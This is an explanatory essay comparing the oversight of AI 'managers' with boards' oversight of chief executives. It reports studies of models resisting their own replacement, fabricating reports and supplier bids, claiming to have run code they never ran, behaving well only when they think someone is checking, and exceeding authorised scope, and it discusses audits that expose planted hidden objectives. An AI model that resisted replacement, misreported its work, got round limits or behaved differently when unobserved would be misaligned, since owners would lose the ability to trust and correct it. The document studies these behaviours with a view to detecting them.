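An AI system could still have a stake in whether it is replaced, even if it feels nothing. One argument, called instrumental convergence, is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running, because it can't reach the goal once someone switches it off. An AI manager whose goal is to sell as much ice cream as possible over the summer will fail if the owner replaces it in June. A model may also imitate the many people in its training data who wrote about being afraid for their jobs.

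An AI manager with a stake in keeping its position would have a reason to do better work, but also a reason to make its work look better than it was. It would be well placed to do so, since it often writes the notes and reports the owner relies on to learn what happened. A chief executive's finance director and staff may contradict her, but in a small shop the AI manager may be the only one to read a supplier's complaint. In tests, some models have acted against their own replacement. Davaripour (2026) notes in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, however, that a label such as "shutdown avoidance" describes behaviour and doesn't imply a motive.

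### When a model judges its own replacement

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested how far an owner could trust an AI system's opinion on whether to replace it. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores an average of 2 percentage points higher on standard tests. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the system already in use and once as the proposed successor, with the same test scores both times.

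A model could reasonably recommend against switching systems for a small improvement, but its recommendation should then be the same whether it is the old system or the new one. Migliarini and colleagues counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role and replacing it when it was in the role of the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their recommendation in this way in more than 40% of scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Versions from the same developer could also differ widely, with rates of 20.3% for GPT-5.1 and 61.3% for GPT-5.2.

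When a model played the old system, its explanations would mention integration risks and switching costs that were not in the scenario, but when it played the new one, it dismissed the same costs and called the small gain a decisive advantage. The bias was strongest when the two systems were nearly equal, which is also when an owner would most want advice.

The researchers also had the models judge the scenarios as outsiders. Outsiders often kept the old system when the improvement was very small, so some reluctance to switch is reasonable. As the improvement grew, outsiders came to favor the new system, but the most biased models kept favoring the old system when they were playing its role. Most of the inconsistency therefore came from incumbents resisting replacement rather than from candidates overselling themselves.

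Small changes in wording made a large difference. The table shows how often two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-30B made inconsistent judgements. Only one of the versions reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| A competitor will answer too | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
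| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's interests before your own | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

The smaller differences in the last column may be noise, because that version's rate varied by about 15 points between runs even with nothing added. Its lower rate when told of an evaluation is also hard to interpret, because long reasoning may help a model recognise that its two answers should agree, or recognise the test and give the expected answer.

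These results don't show that the models wanted to continue. The instructions assigned each model a side, and it may have argued for that side as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures choices, not underlying motives. A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. When the researchers used real models' names and published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any competitor, including some with lower scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed to be replaced by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials, but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%.

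The experiment suggests that an owner should get the recommendation from a model that isn't a candidate, and give it the scores without saying which system is in use. The results are discouraging about deterrence, because the prospect of replacement led many models to change their recommendations in their own favour, and nobody measured whether it made them work any better.

### Continued identity as an incentive

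In a November 2026 preprint, Su proposes deliberately giving AI agents a stake. An agent would keep its name, account, memory and record of service for as long as it performed well. Good work would earn it a larger computing budget and more authority, and the owner could end the relationship by wiping its memory and record. Su claims only that an agent's behaviour might come to depend on this, not that the agent would enjoy any of it.

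The theory resembles Shapiro and Stiglitz's. It describes how much the future counts in the agent's present choices with a number, δ, which is 0 if the future doesn't count at all and approaches 1 if it counts almost as much as the present. The agent works hard if

*δ ≥ (payoff from slacking − payoff from working) / payoff from slacking*

If a task is worth 1 unit to the agent when it works hard and 1.5 when it slacks, the threat of removal deters slacking only if δ, the weight the agent gives future rewards relative to present ones, is at least 0.33. Su argues that the owner can raise δ by preserving the agent's memory and making later rewards depend on its record, so a long relationship can partly replace close checking.

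The formula overstates the threat. Su's contract ends the bonuses after a verified failure, but his outline of the proof assumes that an agent that slacks always loses them and one that works hard always keeps them. In practice, hard work sometimes fails, and slacking sometimes succeeds or goes unnoticed. If hard work succeeds 80% of the time and slacking 50%, and the owner detects half of all failures, δ in the example must be at least 0.83.

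Su's measurements give the theory little support. In a simulation of 3,000 tasks per agent, the full system returned 16.67 units of value for each unit of cost, compared with 7.09 for an agent with fixed instructions and resources. Removing continued identity from the full system lowered the return by only 0.1%, to 16.66. Removing the part that chooses a suitable model and computing budget for each task lowered it by 79%. Su explains that the simulated bonuses already made effort worthwhile, so continued identity had nothing to add. That may be so, but the simulation couldn't have shown that real models respond to the prospect of continuing, because Su programmed the simulated agent to respond that way.

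In Su's small experiment with real models, some prompts told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. The experiment found no detectable effect of incentive wording. When resources were fixed, the success rate was 86.7% with this message and 90% without it. Three of the four kinds of task were too easy to leave much room for improvement. On the fourth, scheduling, the success rate was 53% with the message and 60% without it, but there were only 15 scheduling tasks. A larger model with more computing time and a second attempt solved all 15.

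The model in this test was told of a threat but did not face a real one. Each task was self-contained, and the model had no record of service to protect and no later tasks that depended on the result. A fair test would run agents for months, shut some down for poor work, and give the others reliable information about the shutdowns. Until someone runs such a test, the idea that continued identity motivates AI agents remains a theory.

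Su also warns that an agent that values continuing loses something when it is terminated, so a capable one might learn to protect itself. He would limit this danger by giving new agents little authority and never relying on their own reports. The models in his experiment were almost entirely honest in reporting their results, but their tasks were short and a program checked every answer. A long-serving AI manager that writes its own monthly report would have far more opportunity to mislead its owner.

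### Preserving retired models

If some AI systems do resist replacement, their developers could make being replaced less of a loss for them. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases or uses heavily in-house for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that he had seen nothing comparable from other AI laboratories.

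Anthropic has several reasons to take care in how it retires models. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers want to study old ones. For safety, Anthropic also hopes to retire models in a way they are less likely to resist. More speculatively, the models' own welfare might matter. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users.

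Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. When Anthropic retires a model, the public normally loses access while the company keeps the weights, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users can still choose this model, and that the model has a newsletter for its essays because it asked for somewhere to share its reflections. Anthropic hasn't promised the same to later models, because the cost of keeping models available grows with their number.

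Like severance pay, preserving a replaced AI system's weights reduces what the departing manager loses, and so reduces its reason to resist removal or conceal poor performance. But a chief executive can spend severance on almost anything she wants, while stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them. If an AI manager cares about the summer's ice cream sales, a promise to store it from June onwards doesn't help. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4 argued against its replacement especially when the successor didn't share its values, and keeping the old weights doesn't change the successor's values.

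A chief executive can also read her contract and sue if the company doesn't pay, but a model can't enforce Anthropic's promise. It has information about the promise only if its training data or instructions include it. Neither of Anthropic's announcements reports a test of whether such promises change how models behave.

Preserving an AI manager after replacing it would weaken the threat of removal, as severance pay can for a chief executive, if that threat made the AI manage better. Nobody has shown that it does, so an owner gives up little by preserving the AI.

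## What judging by results does not detect

A board that judges a chief executive by her results doesn't see how she got them. Suppose a supermarket's chief executive has an ability of −2 and invents payments from suppliers that add 3 points to every year's reported result. If her luck is average, the board sees +1 a year. After three years the learning model's estimate of her ability is +0.25, and the board keeps her. A longer record increases the error, because luck averages out over the years and the invented payments don't. After nine years the estimate has risen to +0.5, and the board is more confident in it.

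### Fraud that nobody discovers

Nobody can count undetected frauds directly. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American auditors, to estimate their number. Andersen had audited Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. All of Andersen's clients then came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old fraud, as did short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists.

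Dyck and his co-authors compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could therefore expose this misconduct but couldn't have discouraged it. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then

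*share of fraud normally detected = rate exposed at other companies / rate exposed at former Andersen clients*

The figures imply that about 14% of former Andersen clients had to correct their accounts for earlier misreporting, compared with about 5% of other companies. So only about a third of such misreporting normally comes to light.

| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
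| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to accounts, without clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud alleged in shareholder lawsuits | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

The best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the top two rows because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. If the auditors missed some of it, the true share is lower.

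The method would fail if Andersen's clients had been less honest than other companies. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of actual or probable misconduct for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded, and found no significant difference between the groups.

The exact figure is less certain than the conclusion that most fraud stays hidden. Only about seven of the 21 frauds that auditors exposed were at former Andersen clients. The 168 corrections are a larger sample, but a company can misreport without intending to deceive. Even the securities frauds are allegations that companies settled out of court. With those limits, Dyck and his co-authors estimate that 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

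*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection depended more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC. People were more likely to report a fraud if they had access to the relevant information or could earn money by reporting it.

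### What happens after discovery

Managers rarely keep their jobs after a full investigation into financial misrepresentation. In *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed all 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs, and companies had explicitly fired most of them. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs if the misconduct had cost shareholders more or if the company was better governed.

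Later evidence suggests that boards are more lenient. *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2018) reports that, in cases from 2003 to 2015, companies fired 39% of perpetrators when the misconduct came to light. It also estimates that 25.9% of perpetrators made a net gain from their misconduct even after its discovery. Companies fired only 7% of those who gained.

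The two figures measure different things. Karpoff and colleagues studied people whom an authority had pursued, and counted every job loss up to the end of proceedings that could last years. Amiram and colleagues counted dismissals around the first revelation, and most of their cases were shareholder lawsuits or corrected accounts, where a regulator may not have named a culprit. Amiram and colleagues warn that their estimates of gains and losses involve subjective judgements.

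If 33 of every 100 guilty managers are caught, and between 39% and 93% of those lose their jobs, then between 13 and 31 are removed. Of those who stay, 67 were never caught and at most 20 were caught but kept by a lenient board. These numbers are only illustrative, because the studies cover different cases and the detection rate applies to companies, not people. Even so, better detection would remove more guilty managers than stricter boards would.

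### Nestlé's second inquiry

In September 2025 the Swiss food company Nestlé dismissed its chief executive, Laurent Freixe, after a year in the job over an undisclosed relationship with a direct subordinate, which breached the company's code of conduct (Insurance Journal, *Nestle Plunged Into Turmoil as CEO Fired Over Undisclosed Relationship*, 2025). Staff had raised concerns through Speak Up, an internal reporting channel. *‘A Necessary Decision’* (James, 2025) dates the first concerns to that spring.

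An initial inquiry didn't substantiate the concerns, and Freixe denied the relationship to the board. Staff kept raising the concerns, and Nestlé then ordered an investigation overseen by its chairman and lead independent director, with help from outside lawyers. The investigation led to his dismissal without an exit package.

No sales figure could have revealed Freixe's relationship, and Nestlé's statement, in Yumda's *Nestlé Board appoints Philipp Navratil as CEO*, gives his breach of the code as the reason for the decision. But the company's results may also have influenced it. Nestlé's shares fell 17% under Freixe, and Insurance Journal quotes a large investor who called him a disappointment. A board may find it easier to enforce a code against a chief executive when the company's shares are falling. Jenter and Lewellen's finding that boards seem to overlook misconduct when returns are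 high is consistent with this.

Chance played a larger part in another dismissal that summer. Andy Byron, the chief executive of Astronomer, lost his job in July after a stadium "kiss cam" showed him in an embrace, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kiss Cam to Nestlé* (2025). Boards can't rely on chance to expose misconduct, and even Nestlé's reporting channel worked only because staff persisted after an inquiry had found nothing.

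### A bias that every test shares

The owner of an AI manager can test it 1,000 times, which removes most of the luck. It doesn't remove an error that recurs in every test, just as more years of accounts didn't expose the invented supplier payments. The learning model needs one more term to allow for this:

*test score = ability + bias + luck*

The bias is the same in every test of one model but differs between models. It is positive for a model that does better in tests than in the shop, and negative for one that does worse. If *A*, *B* and *L* are the variances of ability, bias and luck, the weight on the average of *n* test scores is

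*weight = A / (A + B + L/n)*

More tests shrink *L/n* towards zero but do not change *B*. Suppose the bias and ability each have a standard deviation of 2 points, and so a variance of 4, while luck again has a variance of 36.

| Number of tests | Weight without shared bias | Weight with shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
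| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The weight can't exceed 0.5, however many tests the owner runs. Even after a million tests, the remaining uncertainty about the model's ability has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. A board would know as much about an honest chief executive after nine years of results.

The bias also affects the choice between models. An owner who compares many candidates and picks the one with the highest score is partly picking the one whose score the tests inflate most. If the winner averages +4 in the tests, she should expect about +2 on the job. A bias that all the candidates share equally does not affect this comparison, because it cancels out like an industry shock.

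The ceiling depends on the size of the bias, a figure invented for this example. If the bias had a standard deviation of 1 point, the ceiling would be 0.8, and at 4 points it would be 0.2. An owner can raise the ceiling by using different kinds of test. If she divides 1,000 tasks equally among four kinds, each with an independent bias whose standard deviation is 2 points, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.79.

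### Tests that leave something out

A test is usually shorter and tidier than the job. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 finding that Gemma3-27b-it, an open-weight model, reliably produces expressions of apparent emotional distress, but only after several exchanges with a user. An owner who tested it in 1,000 one-question conversations would not see this. A test of a shop manager that stops after a customer's first complaint can't show what happens after the fifth. The Wall Street Journal's vending machine likewise failed only once many more people could talk to it.

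Some harm appears only after the test has ended. Suppose an AI manager saves £500 a month by cancelling the servicing of a shop's refrigerators, and in month 18 they fail at a cost of £15,000. A six-month test would show a gain of £3,000, but over the full 18 months the owner loses £6,000. If the supplier retires the model before the breakdown, the £15,000 will count against its successor.

Comparing the shop with its competitors may not reveal the problem either, because competitors that run the same model may have cancelled their servicing too.

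### Scores that a model can earn without doing the work

A test may measure something that is easier to produce than what the owner wants. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it had no means of running. If a test gives marks for a report that the code works, a false report earns the same marks as a true one. An AI manager could similarly report that it had counted the stock without having done so, and the owner would find out only if she counted it herself.

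This fault is hard to find with ordinary questions. Kane and colleagues saw no sign of it in the responses to their own test prompts. Other researchers had found it in 2026 with a large automated search that kept changing prompts until some produced unexpected behaviour.

When an AI system running a simulated business is scored only on money, the score does not show whether it acted dishonestly. Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in one such simulation. An owner who noticed and retrained it on the same score might stop the fabricated bids without correcting the fault that caused them.

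### Models that behave differently when someone is checking

A model may also respond to cues that distinguish a test from real use. These might be a note that someone will review the replies, or an invented company with suspiciously neat accounts. If training has tied good behaviour to such cues, the model will behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, even without any intention to deceive.

Kane and colleagues built models with this fault. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to misbehave when their instructions indicated that nobody would check the replies. Each version had one bad habit:

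- agreeing with flawed reasoning
- leaving out an obvious danger
- doing only part of a task
- arguing against its own shutdown
- recommending a quick fix that does harm later

The five versions behaved well if the instructions mentioned a review or contained nothing about one. The researchers also trained five control models that always behaved well.

The researchers then tried ten known ways of provoking bad behaviour, such as writing the start of a bad reply for the model to continue. They collected 100 replies per method from each model and had another AI model judge them. The faulty models showed their habits no more often than the controls did. An owner with only these results would have had no reason to prefer an honest model to a faulty one.

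The experiment shows that tests can miss a fault completely. It doesn't show how often this happens with commercial models, because the researchers planted the faults. Evidence from ordinary models is less clear. When Migliarini and colleagues told one model that their self-preservation questions were an evaluation, it gave fewer inconsistent judgements, but the difference may have been noise.

### Looking for a planted objective

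More tests of the same kind can't raise the limit on what an owner can detect, so the owner needs another kind of evidence. In an audit, investigators can search a model's training data, study its internal calculations, or put it in situations designed to expose a particular fault.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether such an audit works. They trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate replies during training, by exploiting what it had learned about their supposed quirks. One supposed quirk was rating recipes higher when they included chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. A cook might find this odd but would have no reason to suspect a general objective behind it.

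Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. Three found it, using the training data, the model's internal calculations and its replies to unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its answers, and it did not find the objective. A firm that licenses a closed model has much the same access as the fourth team.

Three of the four teams succeeded, which is encouraging, but all four examined the same model, and it did have a hidden objective. The exercise therefore can't show how often investigators would report a hidden objective in a model that has none.

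### Exposing a fault by teaching it

Kane and colleagues instead tried limited-parameter finetuning, which relies on how much a model must change to show a bad habit everywhere. A model that already has the habit in some situations should need only a small change, whereas a model without it has to learn it from the beginning.

An auditor first collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected fault. She then trains a copy of the model on them, but lets the training change only a small random fraction of the adjustable weights. For comparison, she trains another copy with all those weights free to change. Finally, she measures how strongly each copy shows the fault:

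*recovered share = score with few weights free / score with all weights free*

She repeats this with a model she believes is clean, or with faults she doesn't suspect. If the suspected model learns the suspected fault much more easily, it probably had the fault already. The comparison fails if so few weights are free that no model learns anything, or so many that every model learns the fault.

| What the researchers tested | What they found |
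|---|---|
| Five models with planted faults, each against a clean control | The method separated all five pairs |
| The same five models, each trained on all five faults | Four of the five readily recovered their own fault and not the others |
| Seven models with faults planted by other researchers | All seven differed from the original model |
| Gemma's expressions of distress | Gemma differed from two models without the habit |
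| Qwen's false claims to have run code | Recovered share of 0.64, against 0.00 for two unrelated faults |

The method found faults that the ten provocations had missed, without recreating the situation that triggers them. In the third row, the training examples were related to the planted faults but didn't match them. For a model that hallucinated citations, for instance, the researchers used examples that named the wrong author. So an owner may not have to guess the fault exactly.

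But she does have to suspect the right kind of fault. Someone who tests for flattery, theft and laziness won't discover that a model puts chocolate in everything. A positive result also doesn't show when the fault appears, so she might know that her manager sometimes ignores risks but not whether this happens in her shop.

The results also come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose the seven models in the third row partly because those models showed their faults clearly. The best fraction of weights varied from 3–10% for most of the planted faults to 10–50% for laziness. An auditor who doesn't know the right fraction has to try several, and may mistake a chance difference at one of them for a fault.

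Kane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say they haven't established how often the method misses faults or raises false alarms. The table above therefore shows successes in selected cases, not a detection rate.

### Why false alarms matter

Suppose 5% of the models an owner considers have a particular hidden fault. An audit catches 80% of the faulty ones but also flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 40 that have the fault and 95 that don't. The chance that a flagged model is faulty is therefore

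*40 / (40 + 95) = 30%*

In this example, the audit's passes are much more reliable than its flags. An owner who replaced every flagged model would be wrong seven times out of ten, but a model that passes has only about a 1% chance of having the fault.

The problem grows with the number of faults she looks for. If she runs 20 independent audits with the same false-alarm rate, 88% of models with none of the faults will fail at least one. She should treat a failure as a reason to investigate, as Nestlé's board eventually did with its staff's complaints. She could read the model's logs for signs of the fault, or repeat the audit with new examples.

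Further audits would at least take little computing time for an owner who holds the weights. Kane and colleagues made 993 training runs on their small models in about 291 hours of processor time, or about 18 minutes each. Customers of a closed model depend on the supplier for such audits, but the researchers suggest that suppliers could adapt their existing retraining services to let customers run them without receiving the weights.

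### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article from that month.

Staying within scope means doing only what the user has permitted. An AI manager allowed to refund up to $30 might issue two $30 refunds to a customer who is owed $60. The customer is happy and the accounts balance, so nothing in the shop's results looks wrong. But the manager has got round a limit the owner set, and it may do the same with a supplier contract.

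OpenAI therefore held the model back because of its conduct, not because of poor work. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI had promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits that promise, but one decision can't show how firmly OpenAI keeps to it.

Acting before release also made the removal easier on customers, because no shop had rewritten its instructions for GPT-6.1 Astra or trained staff to work with it. OpenAI bore most of the cost, in delayed sales. A board rarely gets this chance with a chief executive, because it is hard to observe how she behaves in the job before she has it.

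However, OpenAI could act only because the fault appeared in its tests. A model that exceeded its authority only when nobody seemed to be checking, like the ones Kane and colleagues built, might have passed those tests.

### What an owner can inspect

An owner with full access to an AI manager can examine it in ways that a board can't, and shouldn't, examine a chief executive. She can read the material it was trained on and study the calculations behind a decision. She can offer 1,000 copies the same bribe, then change one word of the offer at a time to see what makes them accept. She can also tell a copy that nobody is watching and see how it behaves, or train it to steal and measure how quickly it learns.

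Even a customer without the weights can usually keep a complete log of what the manager received, wrote and did. Reading all of it may be impractical, but checking a random sample reveals common faults. If a shop's manager mishandles 1% of its decisions and the owner checks 20 of them at random each week, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one bad decision within ten weeks. If it mishandles one in 10,000, her chance is only 2%. She could easily miss a rare but expensive fault, such as a secret deal with a supplier.

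A board also knows roughly what tempts a human chief executive, such as money, status, relationships and the wish to keep her job. It can therefore ask her to declare her shareholdings and outside interests, and can write a code of conduct that covers the likely problems. It can also talk to people who have known her for years. An AI manager has no bank account to examine, and it may have an objective that no human manager would want.

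Investigators can also question a person under oath. Karpoff and colleagues found that 28% of the people in their sample faced criminal charges and penalties, with jail sentences that averaged 4.3 years. A chief executive who faces prison has a strong reason to tell the truth in return for leniency, and so do the colleagues who helped her. An owner can repeatedly ask an AI manager to explain itself, but has no comparable way to deter it from lying.

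The most important difference may be that an AI manager can work with fewer human colleagues. Employees detect fraud partly because they see invoices, emails and stockrooms that directors don't. If an AI manager does the buying, bookkeeping and correspondence itself, fewer people see these things. Replacing the bookkeeper saves a salary but may remove the person most likely to notice that something is wrong. An owner who gives those jobs to an AI system should make sure that remaining staff, customers and suppliers can complain directly to a person, and that the AI manager doesn't handle complaints about itself.
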